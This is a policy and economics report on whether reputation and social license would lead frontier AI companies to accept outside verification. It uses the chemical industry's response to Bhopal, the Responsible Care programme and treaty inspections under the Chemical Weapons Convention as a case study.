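# Reputation and social license as motives for AI companies to accept verification

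## Why would a company invite inspectors?

In verification, outsiders with access to non-public information check whether a company or state is doing what it says or has agreed to do. Financial auditors do this for company accounts, and international inspectors do it for chemical plants that could make weapons. Researchers have proposed it for frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models and include Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. A company may accept verification because a law, customer or insurer requires it, or because it hopes the public will trust it more afterwards. The chemical industry is a much-studied case of that last motive. After a gas leak at Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical firms set up their own safety programme, Responsible Care, and later backed a treaty that lets international inspectors into commercial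 plants.

Major US chemical companies supported the new ban on chemical weapons, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Their support is puzzling, because the same companies worried that compliance would cost more than officials assumed and that inspections would enable industrial espionage. The inspection teams would be multinational, and some inspectors would be citizens of countries whose firms compete with the plant's owner. The International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA), the industry's global trade body, says that during the negotiations the industry considered itself a partner in verification as well as a subject of it. A trade body has an interest in describing events that way, but the congressional office reported the companies' support at the time.

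### Social license and shared reputation

To stay in business, a company needs both legal permits and informal acceptance from the public, its neighbours, its customers and politicians. This informal acceptance is called its social license. In *Social License and Environmental Protection*, Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2004) write that the social license governs how far a company must meet society's expectations and avoid what society, or an influential part of it, finds unacceptable, whether or not those expectations are in law.

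The 2002 draft of *Social License and Environment Protection* describes 14 pulp and paper mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The industry is a hard test of social license because profits are unsteady and buyers seldom pay extra for a cleaner product. On average, the mills discharged 37 percent of the water pollutants their permits allowed. Managers at one mill said they feared informal sanctions from the public and the media more than legal penalties. Two mills in one US state had the same regulators but performed very differently. The cleaner mill was on the waterfront of a fairly large city, in view of downtown offices and watched by several environmental groups, while the other was the main employer in a remote company town.

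Two mills are weak evidence, and Gunningham and colleagues concede that they could not meaningfully quantify social pressure, but their interviews are more useful for understanding how it works. Nobody can revoke a social license directly, so neighbours and campaigners have to act through customers, who can boycott, or officials, who can tighten the rules. A company can ignore campaigners who lack this leverage, as one Canadian mill ignored complaints about unsightly effluent drying on the river banks. Campaigners must also know about the harm. Dioxin in mill effluent became a public cause because chemists had learned to detect it at low levels and people had already heard that it was toxic.

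A social license belongs to one company, or even to one mill, but a bad reputation spreads to other companies in the industry. King, Lenox and Barnett (2002) coined the term "reputation commons" for the situation in which one firm's actions change how observers judge other firms. A plainer term is shared reputation, the standing that companies in one industry have in common because outsiders cannot tell them apart. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) cites signs of it in the stock market. When one pharmaceutical company recalled a drug, a portfolio of shares in 50 rivals fell 1 percent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors suffered a larger loss than the company that had made them. Barnett and King note that such studies do not show why rivals' shares fall. Investors may suspect that rivals have the same fault, or they may expect regulators to punish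 the whole industry.

Regulators sometimes hold a whole industry responsible for harm that only some firms caused. The US government, for example, could not establish which firms had contributed to toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee for the cleanup. Ordinary observers know less than a regulator. Yue and Ingram point out in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem* that firms in one industry use similar technology and practices, that most outsiders lack the knowledge to judge each firm separately, and that people remember extreme events best. One catastrophe can therefore determine what the public thinks of companies that had no part in it.

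### Two responses to a bad shared name

A company in this position can try to distinguish itself from its industry or work with its rivals to improve the whole industry's reputation. Winn, MacDonald and Zietsma (2008), in *Managing Industry Reputation*, call these competitive and collective reputation management, and they followed both through two decades of disputes over forestry and salmon farming in British Columbia. The forest companies at first worked together, paying for a $1 million advertising campaign and founding a second trade association to argue their case. Some firms abandoned this joint approach in 1998, and the same thing happened in salmon farming in 2003. Winn and colleagues found that some of the defectors left to secure their own survival, not only to gain an edge over competitors.

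The foresters' campaign also shows that an industry can try to improve its shared reputation without changing what its members do. Raising standards together is more demanding, and competitors have trouble agreeing to do it. After investigators exposed a sweatshop in El Monte, California, in 1995, some of the state's clothing firms proposed an alliance against sweatshops, but their rivals suspected a competitive trick and stayed out. Each firm can also hope to benefit from a better shared reputation while others pay for it. *The Benefit of Collective Reputation* (Neeman, Öry and Yu, 2017) analyses a model in which two firms sell under one brand and customers cannot tell them apart. In this model, sharing a brand makes a good reputation harder to establish in the long run, because each firm relies on the other's investment in quality.

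Companies that set themselves apart with higher standards can still become targets for activists. Nike, Gap and Starbucks faced protests and boycotts even though, according to Yue and Ingram, they offered better working conditions than their peers. Activists may even prefer to target such companies because they are more likely to give in.

Yue and Ingram studied a collective response that worked, the New York Clearing House Association. Its member banks all faced the danger that a panic at one would spread to the rest, and they gave the association the power to inspect, punish and expel members. The banks were a close-knit community with a history of cooperation, which gave them more to lose by cheating, so an industry of distant rivals could not easily repeat their success.

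### When verification works as a signal

A careful company that wants to distinguish itself from careless ones has to convince people who cannot see inside it. Its word is weak evidence, since a careless company would say the same. Verification helps only if it is more burdensome for careless companies than for careful ones. Admitting an inspector takes some of a careful company's staff time and privacy, but a careless company must first fix whatever the inspector would find or have it exposed.

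Suppose that a firm gains an amount B when outsiders believe it to be careful. Verification separates the two kinds of firm when

cost to a careful firm < B < cost to a careless firm.

Outsiders can tell which firms are careful by who volunteers, provided that careful firms volunteer and careless firms do not. Barnett and King take the conditions for this from the economist Michael Spence. Membership must benefit good performers on balance but be too burdensome for poor performers. Someone credible, usually a third-party auditor, must check compliance. Outsiders must also be able to reward or punish individual firms, for instance by buying from them or boycotting them.

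Each side of the inequality can fail. If the company picks a lenient auditor, a careless firm's cost of joining drops below B, everyone joins, and outsiders can't use membership to identify the careful firms. The other side can fail because inspectors might leak trade secrets. A leaked process design harms a careful firm as much as a careless one, and perhaps more if the careful firm has the better technology. That risk raises the cost of joining without helping outsiders tell firms apart, and if it raises the careful firm's cost above B, nobody joins.

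Some evidence supports this argument. In *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, Prakash and Potoski find that firms in ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management with outside audits, on average pollute less and comply better with regulations. The standard may have improved those firms or attracted firms that were already cleaner. In either case, customers can use certification to identify suppliers that tend to be cleaner.

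If every company has to admit inspectors, agreeing to inspection no longer sets a company apart, although a bad finding still would. The wish to look better than its rivals therefore gives a company a reason to invite an assessor, but not to support a universal duty. Its reason to support that duty has to come from the reputation it shares with the rest of the industry.

### Four steps of outside control

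The table ranks four levels of outside control that a company can accept. The lowest, self-report, is not verification because no outsider checks it.

| Step | Who checks | Who sets the terms | How a company gets out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The company's own staff | The company | It stops reporting |
| Assessor admitted by contract | An outside organisation | The company and the assessor | It ends the contract or lets it lapse |
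| Domestic government inspection | Officials of the state where it operates | Lawmakers and regulators | It wins a change in the law, wins in court or moves abroad |
| Treaty inspection | Staff of an international body | The states that joined the treaty | Its state renegotiates or leaves the treaty, or the company drops the regulated activity |

The contract step includes third-party certification such as ISO 14001, inspection by an association that a firm has chosen to join, and the embedded evaluators that some AI companies have promised to admit. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors with access close to that of staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at the start of 2026, AI developers who gave outsiders non-public information typically did so under custom contracts whose terms the public rarely saw, and that the developers could substantially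 influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

A company could in principle agree by contract to very deep scrutiny and still keep the right to end it. An embedded evaluator, for example, may read internal documents that no treaty inspector would see. Brundage and colleagues measure depth with four "AI Assurance Levels", which rise as auditors rely less on what the company tells them. Only at the highest level could auditors rule out serious deception by the company, and the researchers judged the top two levels not yet feasible. Even if a company accepts deep scrutiny by contract, it may have agreed because it could choose the assessor and leave, so its consent is weak evidence that it would accept inspections under a treaty.

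### A routine treaty inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, shows what the top step involves for a chemical plant. A company that makes, processes or uses certain "dual-use" chemicals, which have ordinary commercial uses but can also go into weapons, first declares its activities to an office of its own government. The government passes the declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The first declarations were due 30 days after the treaty took effect, and annual production reports are due 90 days after the end of each calendar year.

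Inspectors from the OPCW may then visit. The plant receives advance notice of a routine inspection, and the treaty limits how long the team may stay. The government can negotiate a facility agreement with the OPCW that sets the terms and scope of visits to a particular site. The company may limit access by shrouding sensitive equipment while the team checks that the plant is not making weapons. The treaty also provides for challenge inspections, which pursue suspicions that routine visits have not settled, but the Office of Technology Assessment expected few of them at declared plants.

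The office concluded that companies could manage the risk to trade secrets if they prepared, and that inspections might increase the threat of espionage only marginally because spies have many other methods. It expected the extra paperwork to affect small firms more than large ones. These forecasts were made before any inspector had entered a plant under the treaty, but they do show that the procedure can reduce the burden of inspection on an honest company without giving it a veto.

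### An invented example with five firms

In an example with invented figures, five firms of equal size share a reputation. A disaster at any of them would cost the industry $10 billion in lost sales, new regulation and more expensive insurance, split equally, or $2 billion per firm. Verification at one firm costs that firm $50 million and cuts the probability of a disaster by one percentage point.

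Verification at a single firm costs $50 million and brings the industry one percent of $10 billion, or $100 million. But the firm that pays receives only one percent of its own $2 billion, or $20 million. It would lose $30 million by accepting alone, so it refuses. It also refuses if the other four have already accepted, because their verification brings it $80 million for free, while joining them would leave it with $50 million, which is $100 million less the $50 million cost. If all five firms reason this way, none accepts.

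Now suppose a rule requires all five firms to accept inspectors. The probability of a disaster falls by five percentage points, and each firm gains $100 million and pays $50 million, for a net gain of $50 million. So a firm that would turn away an inspector when acting alone has a sound commercial reason to ask for a rule that applies to all of them.

Whether a firm accepts verification depends on the cost. Below $20 million, a firm would volunteer alone, and above $100 million, it would oppose even a rule that bound all five firms. If inspectors leaked secrets worth $60 million at each firm, the cost would rise from $50 million to $110 million, and the firms would no longer support the rule. At the original $50 million, a firm would accept verification without waiting for the others if it brought that firm more than $30 million in extra business.

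The example also assumes that each firm's verification helps by the same amount whatever the others do. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, a study of European chlorine producers, suggests that an industry's reputation increasingly depends on its weakest member. Suppose the five-point reduction comes only when all five firms have accepted. The first firm to accept gains nothing by doing so, but the last spends $50 million and gains $100 million. Firms therefore need confidence that the others will join, and compulsion is not the only way to provide it.

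Each firm's gain from a domestic law also depends on how many of its competitors operate abroad, beyond the law's reach. Under the original figures, if two of the five firms were abroad, each of the three at home would spend $50 million and gain $60 million, while the two abroad would gain $60 million and spend nothing. If only two firms were at home, each would spend $50 million and gain $40 million, so they would have reason to fight the law. A treaty covering all five would restore each firm's $50 million surplus.

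## What did Bhopal cost the chemical industry, and how did the industry respond?

In the early hours of 3 December 1984, a cloud of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical used to make pesticides, escaped from the American company Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal. Estimates of the dead range from 2,000 to 20,000. *Contagion Effects in the Chemical Industry Following the Bhopal Disaster* (Kalra, Henderson and Raines, 1995) gives at least 2,000 and mentions estimates of up to 5,000. *Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value* (Blacconiere and Patten, 1994) puts the toll at about 4,000 dead and 200,000 injured. The figure of 20,000 comes from *Responsible Care in the Chemical Sector*, a presentation by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran. The estimates probably differ partly because some include people who died of their injuries months or years later.

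A decade after the leak, Kalra and colleagues wrote that no investigation had conclusively established how it happened. Union Carbide blamed sabotage, while the competing explanation was poor maintenance and a mistake by a badly trained employee. In February 1989 the company settled the Indian government's claims for $470 million. Its competitors owed the victims nothing, but the leak affected them too.

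### The cost to other companies

Chemical companies were already unpopular before Bhopal. In the early 1980s, Dow Canada compared public opinion at different distances from its plants. *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004) reports that people within six kilometres had views about Dow itself, while those farther away judged Dow by their opinion of the whole industry. A good safety record therefore earned Dow credit only among its neighbours, and most voters lived elsewhere. Public opinion of the industry had been worsening since the 1970s, when a plant at Seveso, Italy, released dioxin and residents of Love Canal, New York, learned that they lived beside a chemical waste dump.

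The industry's reputation was still poor several years after Bhopal. In mid-1987 the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), the main US trade association, surveyed its members, and all of them ranked the public's negative view of the industry as their first or second problem. By the time of a 1990 US poll, the industry's public acceptability had dropped to 25 percent, and only the tobacco industry did worse. Over 60 percent of the public rated the chemical industry "very harmful to the environment". *Policing Pollution* (Gunningham 1994), a report by the Australian legal scholar who later co-wrote the study of pulp mills, gives these results. The 1990 poll can't isolate the effect of Bhopal, because Seveso and Love Canal came before Bhopal and the Exxon Valdez oil spill came after it.

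The effect on legislation is easier to trace. In August 1985 a toxic cloud leaked from Union Carbide's plant at Institute, West Virginia, and more than 100 people needed hospital treatment. Union Carbide was the only US producer of methyl isocyanate, which it made at Institute. The leak made it hard for the industry to argue that such accidents happened only in poor countries.

Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in 1986. The act required companies to tell local emergency planners about hazardous chemicals on their sites and report their toxic releases to the government every year. The government published the reports as the Toxics Release Inventory. Companies with good safety records had to comply too.

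In the six days after the inventory first appeared in 1989, share prices fell by an average of 1.2 percent, according to an earlier study cited in *How Does the Stock Market Respond to Chemical Disasters?* (Capelle-Blancard and Laguna, 2010). The inventory also let outsiders compare industries. Gunningham puts the chemical industry's releases at 1.59 billion pounds, which was 44 percent of the national total and three times as much as the next industry, metals.

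The right-to-know rules were part of a larger law, the Superfund Amendments and Reauthorization Act, which also covered the cleanup of waste dumps. *Environmental Information and Market Reactions to Environmental Legislation* reports that share-price losses in response to the law were larger for chemical companies with more exposure to cleanup costs. Investors were therefore reacting at least partly to the cost of cleaning up old waste, which had nothing to do with Bhopal.

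### What investors thought

Economists measure the effect of a disaster on share prices with an event study. They first estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, and then calculate how far they depart from that pattern after the event:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return).

Here α is the share's usual daily drift and β is its sensitivity to the market. The sum of the abnormal returns over several days estimates what the event cost shareholders.

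Blacconiere and Patten found that chemical companies other than Union Carbide fell significantly in value after Bhopal. Companies that had disclosed more about environmental matters in their financial reports before the leak lost less. Investors may have expected new regulation and thought these companies were better prepared for it. Heflin and Wallace, in *The BP Oil Spill*, accept that the industry lost value but call the evidence on disclosure weak.

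Kalra and colleagues measured daily losses separately for Union Carbide, companies that used similar chemicals (cyanates or isocyanates), and chemical companies that did not. The table gives their estimates of cumulative abnormal returns.

| Group | First five trading days | Lowest point | 20 trading days after the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union Carbide | −25.7% | −34.5% | −25.7% |
| Companies using similar chemicals | −1.9% | −2.7% | +1.1% |
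| Other chemical companies | −1.2% | −1.7% | +0.2% |

The five-day losses of the last two groups are statistically significant only at the lenient 10 percent level, and their final gains are indistinguishable from zero. These companies lost a little for about two weeks and then recovered fully. Capelle-Blancard and Laguna studied 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries between 1990 and 2005 and found that the companies responsible lost an average of 1.3 percent of their market value in two days. For a short time, uninvolved companies lost about as much over Bhopal as a company typically loses over an explosion of its own. But the quick recovery makes it hard to argue that shareholders forced the industry to reform.

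Barnett and King found longer-lasting damage. In their data on the US chemical industry, accidents at one company hurt other companies more after a major industry crisis than before it. But a later study of US chemical incidents by Brown, Corbet and colleagues found that competitors lose value when ten or more people are hurt or killed and gain value when the harm is minor. If Barnett and King are right, Bhopal gave each company a stronger financial interest in how safely its competitors ran their plants, even though its own shares had recovered within a month.

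### Canadian principles older than the disaster

The industry's best-known response, Responsible Care, began in Canada, and accounts of its origin conflict. The Chemical Institute of Canada's *Responsible Care* dates the guiding principles to "1979, following the Bhopal disaster", although the disaster happened five years later. Moffet and colleagues also give 1979, but for a one-page, non-binding policy statement by the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association, which a dozen members signed in 1983. The association, now called the Chemistry Industry Association of Canada, gives a similar account in its *History of Responsible Care® Canada*. According to that history, twelve industry leaders took part in a government-commissioned study in 1983, and their report, published in February 1984, included a signed statement of principles.

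Both accounts probably describe the same signatures, since the numbers match. The principles therefore predate Bhopal by ten months counting from publication, and probably by five years counting from the first draft. But the Canadian companies had no binding commitment until Bhopal, and several had refused to sign even a voluntary one because their lawyers feared that a judge might use the statement as the standard of proper care after an accident.

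The disaster, together with a 1984 poll showing wide distrust of the industry, overcame this resistance. The association made commitment to the policy a condition of membership and asked companies to audit the safety of their plants. Moffet and colleagues date the membership rule to 1984, and the association dates the launch of Responsible Care to 1985. Because Bhopal happened in December 1984, the two events may have been only a few weeks apart.

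The association then turned its principles into six codes of practice with 152 elements, covering a chemical's life from research to waste disposal. Company specialists wrote the drafts and submitted them to a National Advisory Panel of 12 unpaid outsiders, including environmental and labour advocates. The panel first met in 1986, and each draft went through six or seven rounds on average. Outsiders thus had a real part in writing the rules, but the association did not introduce external checks on compliance until 1994.

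Large companies led this effort, and they had the most to gain. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, argues that a few very large firms carry much of such an industry's shared reputation, because the public notices them and holds them responsible for the rest. In the previous section's invented example, five equal firms each refused to pay for verification alone. Suppose instead that one firm would bear 60 percent of the $10 billion loss from a disaster. Verification that cuts the probability of a disaster by one percentage point would then be worth $60 million to that firm, so it would pay the $50 million cost even if no other firm did. A small, little-known company would not have this incentive, and Moffet and colleagues report that many small specialty producers were outside the Canadian association.

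### What American companies promised

The CMA first responded to Bhopal with a narrower programme, Community Awareness and Emergency Response, which it started in 1985. Companies were to tell people near their plants about chemical hazards and help local officials plan for accidents. The federal law of 1986 made some of this work compulsory.

Responsible Care came to the United States two years after that law. The board of the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) approved it in September 1988, and on 30 October the members changed the bylaws to make participation an obligation of membership, according to the association's *1990-1991 Directory* (1990). Nash gives 1989, but the association's record is more precise and closer to the events. The obligation applied to the CMA's roughly 180 members, which together had more than 90 percent of US capacity for basic industrial chemicals.

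Members signed ten guiding principles. They promised to respond to community concerns, give health and safety priority in planning, run their plants in a way that protected employees and the public, and report hazards promptly to officials, workers, customers and the public. They also promised to help solve problems caused by past waste disposal. Codes of management practice would turn these principles into goals, which members had to make "continuous good faith efforts to attain". A company that made those efforts could miss a goal and still meet its obligation.

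Nash notes that the codes generally set no performance standards. For example, a member company had to reduce the risks of transporting chemicals by measures "appropriate to the risk", but decided for itself what was appropriate. At first, members also had no deadline for implementing the codes.

Members evaluated themselves and sent progress reports to the CMA, but only a consultant who compiled the results for the whole membership knew how any one company was doing. The CMA also had a Public Advisory Panel to help the industry identify public concerns and develop programmes in response, but the panel did not inspect plants. The original American programme therefore relied on self-report, the lowest of the four steps of outside control, and outsiders could not tell from membership which companies were careful.

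### Regaining trust or heading off law

According to Moffet and colleagues, the Canadian programme was meant to win back public trust and to "forestall or influence" regulation, both by improving safety and community relations. The two motives are difficult to separate because distrust makes new laws more likely, but they would lead companies to act differently. A company that wants only to avoid a law has to satisfy legislators until the threat has passed, while one that needs the trust of its neighbours, customers and recruits has to keep earning it.

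The Canadian record strongly supports the regulatory motive. The signatures of 1983 came out of a study of how government should regulate the industry. Ottawa was reviewing its law on environmental contaminants, and company leaders were alarmed by the growth of regulation in the United States. Jean Bélanger, president of the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association, warned in a speech that a distrusted industry could become "the target of harsh and perhaps unmanageable restrictions". The association's policy statement also called for government rules that had scientific support, were realistic about costs and benefits, and protected confidential information that affected companies' competitiveness. One of the CMA's ten principles likewise committed members to help create "responsible laws".

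Nash takes a similar view of the American programme, describing such codes as mainly a defence against regulation. But the right-to-know law was already in force by 1988, so Responsible Care could at most head off further laws. In 1990 Congress still required chemical plants to prepare plans for preventing accidental releases.

Other evidence suggests that companies cared about public opinion for more than its effect on law. Gunningham lists several other harms from a bad image, including trouble finding communities that would accept a new plant and trouble recruiting managers and scientists. Industry speakers described the danger as losing what scholars now call a social license. Pierre Choquette, a division president at the Canadian company NOVA, said in 1990 that Responsible Care was "absolutely essential to the survival of our industry". An Australian industry spokesman said in 1992 that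 businesses survive only while they have "society's acceptance for their activities". Some of these speakers were addressing other industry people, so they had less reason to flatter the public, but they had reason to exaggerate the danger because they were trying to persuade reluctant companies to pay for the programme.

Nash also compares chemical companies with drug makers. A 1998 study attributed more than 100,000 US deaths a year to the side effects of medicines, yet the public regarded the drug industry fairly well, and that industry had no plans for a code. Nash's explanation is that patients experience the benefit of a medicine, while most chemicals go to other manufacturers and reach the public only inside finished goods. The comparison supports the view that industries adopt codes because of bad public opinion, and not because of harm alone. It doesn't show whether chemical companies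 were trying to repair their reputation or avoid regulation, since drug makers already needed government approval for their products and had less regulation left to avoid.

Critics at the time suspected that the industry wanted little more than a better image. The criminologist John Braithwaite wrote in 1993 that self-regulation is often an attempt to convince the public that an irresponsible industry is responsible. Gunningham reports that sceptics of Responsible Care saw it as a cheap substitute for an expensive cleanup, with pictures of dolphins beside oil tankers and wildflowers around chemical plants. Executives answered that publicity had already failed, and one said the major companies had concluded that they could not "advertise their way out of it".

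Gunningham partly agreed with the executives, because an explosion is too visible for a company to hide with advertising. But he thought the pressure for short-term profit would tempt companies to neglect their promises. One advocate of the programme had offered the slogan "Don't trust us, track us", but the original American rules gave the public no way to track the companies. Gunningham proposed that government and independent third parties help oversee Responsible Care, with outside audits of what companies reported about themselves.

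## Did Responsible Care change conduct as well as image?

Between 1987 and 1996, US chemical companies cut their toxic emissions by almost half, after adjusting for each chemical's toxicity. Responsible Care began partway through that period, but companies outside the programme were cutting emissions too, so researchers have to estimate what members would have done without it. That is difficult because members were different from the start. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than other companies in the industry, and that they polluted more than companies of similar size in the same lines of business.

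King and Lenox suggest that dirtier companies joined because they had more to learn from other members and were more likely to face lawsuits and protests. After an accident, a company could point to its membership as evidence that it had followed accepted practice.

### Pollution

King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, the federal record of emissions, for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by how small a spill the law requires companies to report. A pound of a chemical with a one-pound limit therefore counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of one with a 5,000-pound limit. They then scored each plant against others in the same line of business:

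relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions predicted from the plant's size, sector and year.

From 1990 to 1996, members improved this score more slowly than non-members. The gap was 0.045 points a year, on a scale where one point is roughly the normal spread among plants in a sector. It was statistically significant, but not when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself at other times, which removes any fixed difference between members and non-members. That test relies on the few companies that joined or left during those years. King and Lenox describe the evidence that members did worse as weak, but they are more confident that members did no better.

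King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. Non-members cut their emissions faster after 1990, while members continued at about their old pace. They suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. Another possibility is that members had reported their early emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier than they were and leave them fewer easy cuts to make.

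Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, argue that King and Lenox did not adequately account for companies choosing whether to join. The programme would look worse than it was if companies that found pollution hard to reduce joined for help, and better than it was if companies that were going to clean up anyway joined for the publicity.

They solved this by finding a reason for joining that was unrelated to the plant under study. For example, if local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less because it already has to do some of the work. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. The pressure in New Jersey doesn't directly affect pollution in Louisiana, so if the Louisiana plant's pollution differs from that of similar plants outside the programme, membership is a plausible cause.

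In the final version of their study, published in 2013 and covering 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, toxicity-weighted pollution at members' plants was an estimated 15.9 percent higher than at comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4 percent a year, so membership offset nearly four years of that decline. An earlier version, with 2,735 plants, showed no reduction in pollution from membership. It showed an increase of 7 to 9 percent in air pollution per employee, but only under some statistical assumptions. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain.

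The conclusion also depends heavily on the adjustment for companies' choice to join. In the unadjusted figures from the earlier version, members cut their air pollution per employee by 11.8 percent a year between 1990 and 2000, against 2.6 percent for non-members. The adjustment is valid only if a company's cleanup at one plant doesn't make cleanup at its other plants much cheaper. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical checks on that assumption, but it is open to doubt because engineers share methods within a company. Even so, neither research team found that joining reduced pollution after adjusting for differences between the companies.

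### Accidents

The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years, counting accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. They estimate that membership prevented 2.99 such accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3 percent.

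The unadjusted figures again show more accidents among members. In a presentation of the work, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran report 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year for members and 1.12 for non-members. They credit the programme with a large benefit because their model predicts that members would have had 4.31 accidents without it. That is almost four times the non-member rate, and it is hard to believe that members were so much more dangerous. The estimated benefit is statistically significant only at the lenient 10 percent level, and for fatal accidents alone it is indistinguishable from zero.

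The prediction relies on another outside reason for joining. US law required companies to control certain hazardous air pollutants, so companies that emitted a lot of them had to clean up anyway and could join Responsible Care at little extra cost. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran assume that a company's mix of pollutants does not itself affect accidents. That assumption could fail if companies with hazardous emissions also run more dangerous processes, so the economists adjusted for each plant's pollution intensity. They also note that filtering waste air is a different job from preventing explosions.

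A simpler method, which matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, less than a quarter of the main estimate. Matching cannot correct for differences that the data do not record, but it does not depend on the assumption about air pollutants. Across the 1,037 member plants, the smaller reduction would still mean about seven fewer accidents a year. At $26 million of property damage each, that would save about $180 million a year. The evidence favours some improvement in safety, probably much smaller than 69 percent.

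To explain why the programme reduced accidents but not pollution, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point to what each improvement costs a company and what it brings in return. Fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs, and managers can prevent some accidents by paying more attention. Responsible Care encouraged that attention by requiring plants to audit their own safety and chief executives to sign an annual report on it. Executives of leading companies also pressed laggards at regional meetings, and workers had their own reasons to cooperate. Cutting emissions, however, often requires new equipment, and a company might get nothing back for the expense because the law did not limit several of the chemicals in the inventory.

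This explanation fits the theory of free-riding, in which companies leave competitors to pay for a shared benefit. A company keeps most of the savings from making its own plant safer but shares the reputational benefit of lower emissions with the whole industry. If the explanation is right, Responsible Care improved conduct mainly where companies had something to gain besides a better reputation.

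### Protecting a reputation without changing conduct

The programme may still have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King examined 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, and measured how the shares of other companies with chemical operations moved over the next five days. Before Bhopal, a typical accident reduced the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3 percent. Between Bhopal and the end of 1989, the loss was about 1.1 percent. After Responsible Care began, it was negligible.

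The drop after 1989 could have had other causes. Memories of Bhopal were fading, and the new right-to-know law was giving investors more information. Barnett and King found no statistically significant effect of time since Bhopal. They also found that an accident at a member company did less harm to other companies once the programme existed, which suggests that membership mattered. But their models explain only 1 or 2 percent of the movement in share prices, and Barnett and King did not observe what companies told the public.

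Barnett and King found no sign that investors marked down members' shares less than non-members' when another company had an accident, as they should have if they took membership as proof of a careful company. A company that joined did reduce the harm its own accidents did to its competitors. The study therefore leaves open why companies kept paying for the programme when they could have enjoyed much of the benefit without joining. Barnett and King mention one suggestion, that large chemical companies used their power as customers to make smaller suppliers take part.

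Barnett and King think outreach explains how the programme could reduce the harm from an accident even if members polluted as much as before. Members gave thousands of plant tours and worked with local officials, and the CMA spent millions on advertising. After an accident, the association could quickly put emergency crews in touch with experts on the chemicals involved. One city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said, "I don't harbor the fears that I had", and praised the company for being open.

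An invented example shows why such a tour matters. Suppose that a well-run plant has a 2 percent chance of a serious accident each year and a badly run plant has a 10 percent chance. Neighbours who know nothing about their plant think it equally likely to be either. If it then has an accident, they should put the probability that it is badly run at

(0.5 × 10%) ÷ (0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2%) = 83%.

If a tour had already persuaded them that the probability of bad management was only 5 percent, the same accident would raise it to about 21 percent. They would be much less likely to demand new laws or a closure, even though nobody had changed the plant's equipment or procedures. Only someone who can check the plant can tell whether the tour gave them an accurate picture of a well-run plant or charmed them into trusting a badly run one.

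King and Lenox worry that the common code is a "smoke screen" that lets a poor performer enjoy the programme's good name without doing the work it requires, as long as outsiders can't easily judge each company.

### The critics and the industry's reply

The CMA had little power over such companies. Antitrust law restricts the penalties competitors can agree to impose on one another. The association could in principle revoke a company's membership, but by 2000 it had never expelled one for failing to follow the codes. Its approach, which one of its own board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", relied on embarrassment, help for members who were falling behind and pressure from other executives.

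*Trust Us, Don't Track Us* (LaPlante, 1998), published in January 1998 by the US Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, tested the industry's invitation to "track us". The group's staff and volunteers telephoned 187 member plants in 25 states and asked seven basic questions. They could not reach anyone able to answer at 39 percent of the plants, and the contact answered none of the questions at another 18 percent. Only 22 percent answered every question. The group was campaigning for stronger disclosure laws, and its sample may not represent all members because it had picked plants with large toxic releases, whose neighbours had the most reason to ask.

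LaPlante also notes that the CMA was fighting the expansion of the right-to-know law at the time. It had sued the government over the addition of 152 chemicals to the Toxics Release Inventory and opposed rules that would have made companies report which toxic chemicals they used. The industry was asking the public to track it while opposing the disclosure of some of the data the public would have needed to do so.

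In 2002, Michael Lenox told the Duke Chronicle, a university newspaper, that many members were doing next to nothing and cancelling out the efforts of companies such as DuPont. Terry Yosie, the industry's vice president for Responsible Care, did not dispute the findings in his reply to the newspaper. He said the programme was taking the criticism seriously and had changed significantly that year, with a new management system and a compulsory security programme that outsiders would verify.

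The trade press was more favourable to the programme. Basta (2004), in *Caring about responsible care*, wrote that emissions were falling, workplaces were becoming safer and government agencies had borrowed the industry's security rules. He accepted that the programme might have begun as a defence against regulation, but thought its later development remarkable. The accident study gives his claim about safety some support. His point about emissions does not answer the critics, who agreed that emissions were falling but asked whether members were cutting them faster than non-members.

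### The slow arrival of outside checks

The American programme relied entirely on self-reporting until 1996, when the association added a voluntary review by peers. Reviewers checked whether a company had suitable management systems, but did not measure its emissions or look for violations of the law (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*).

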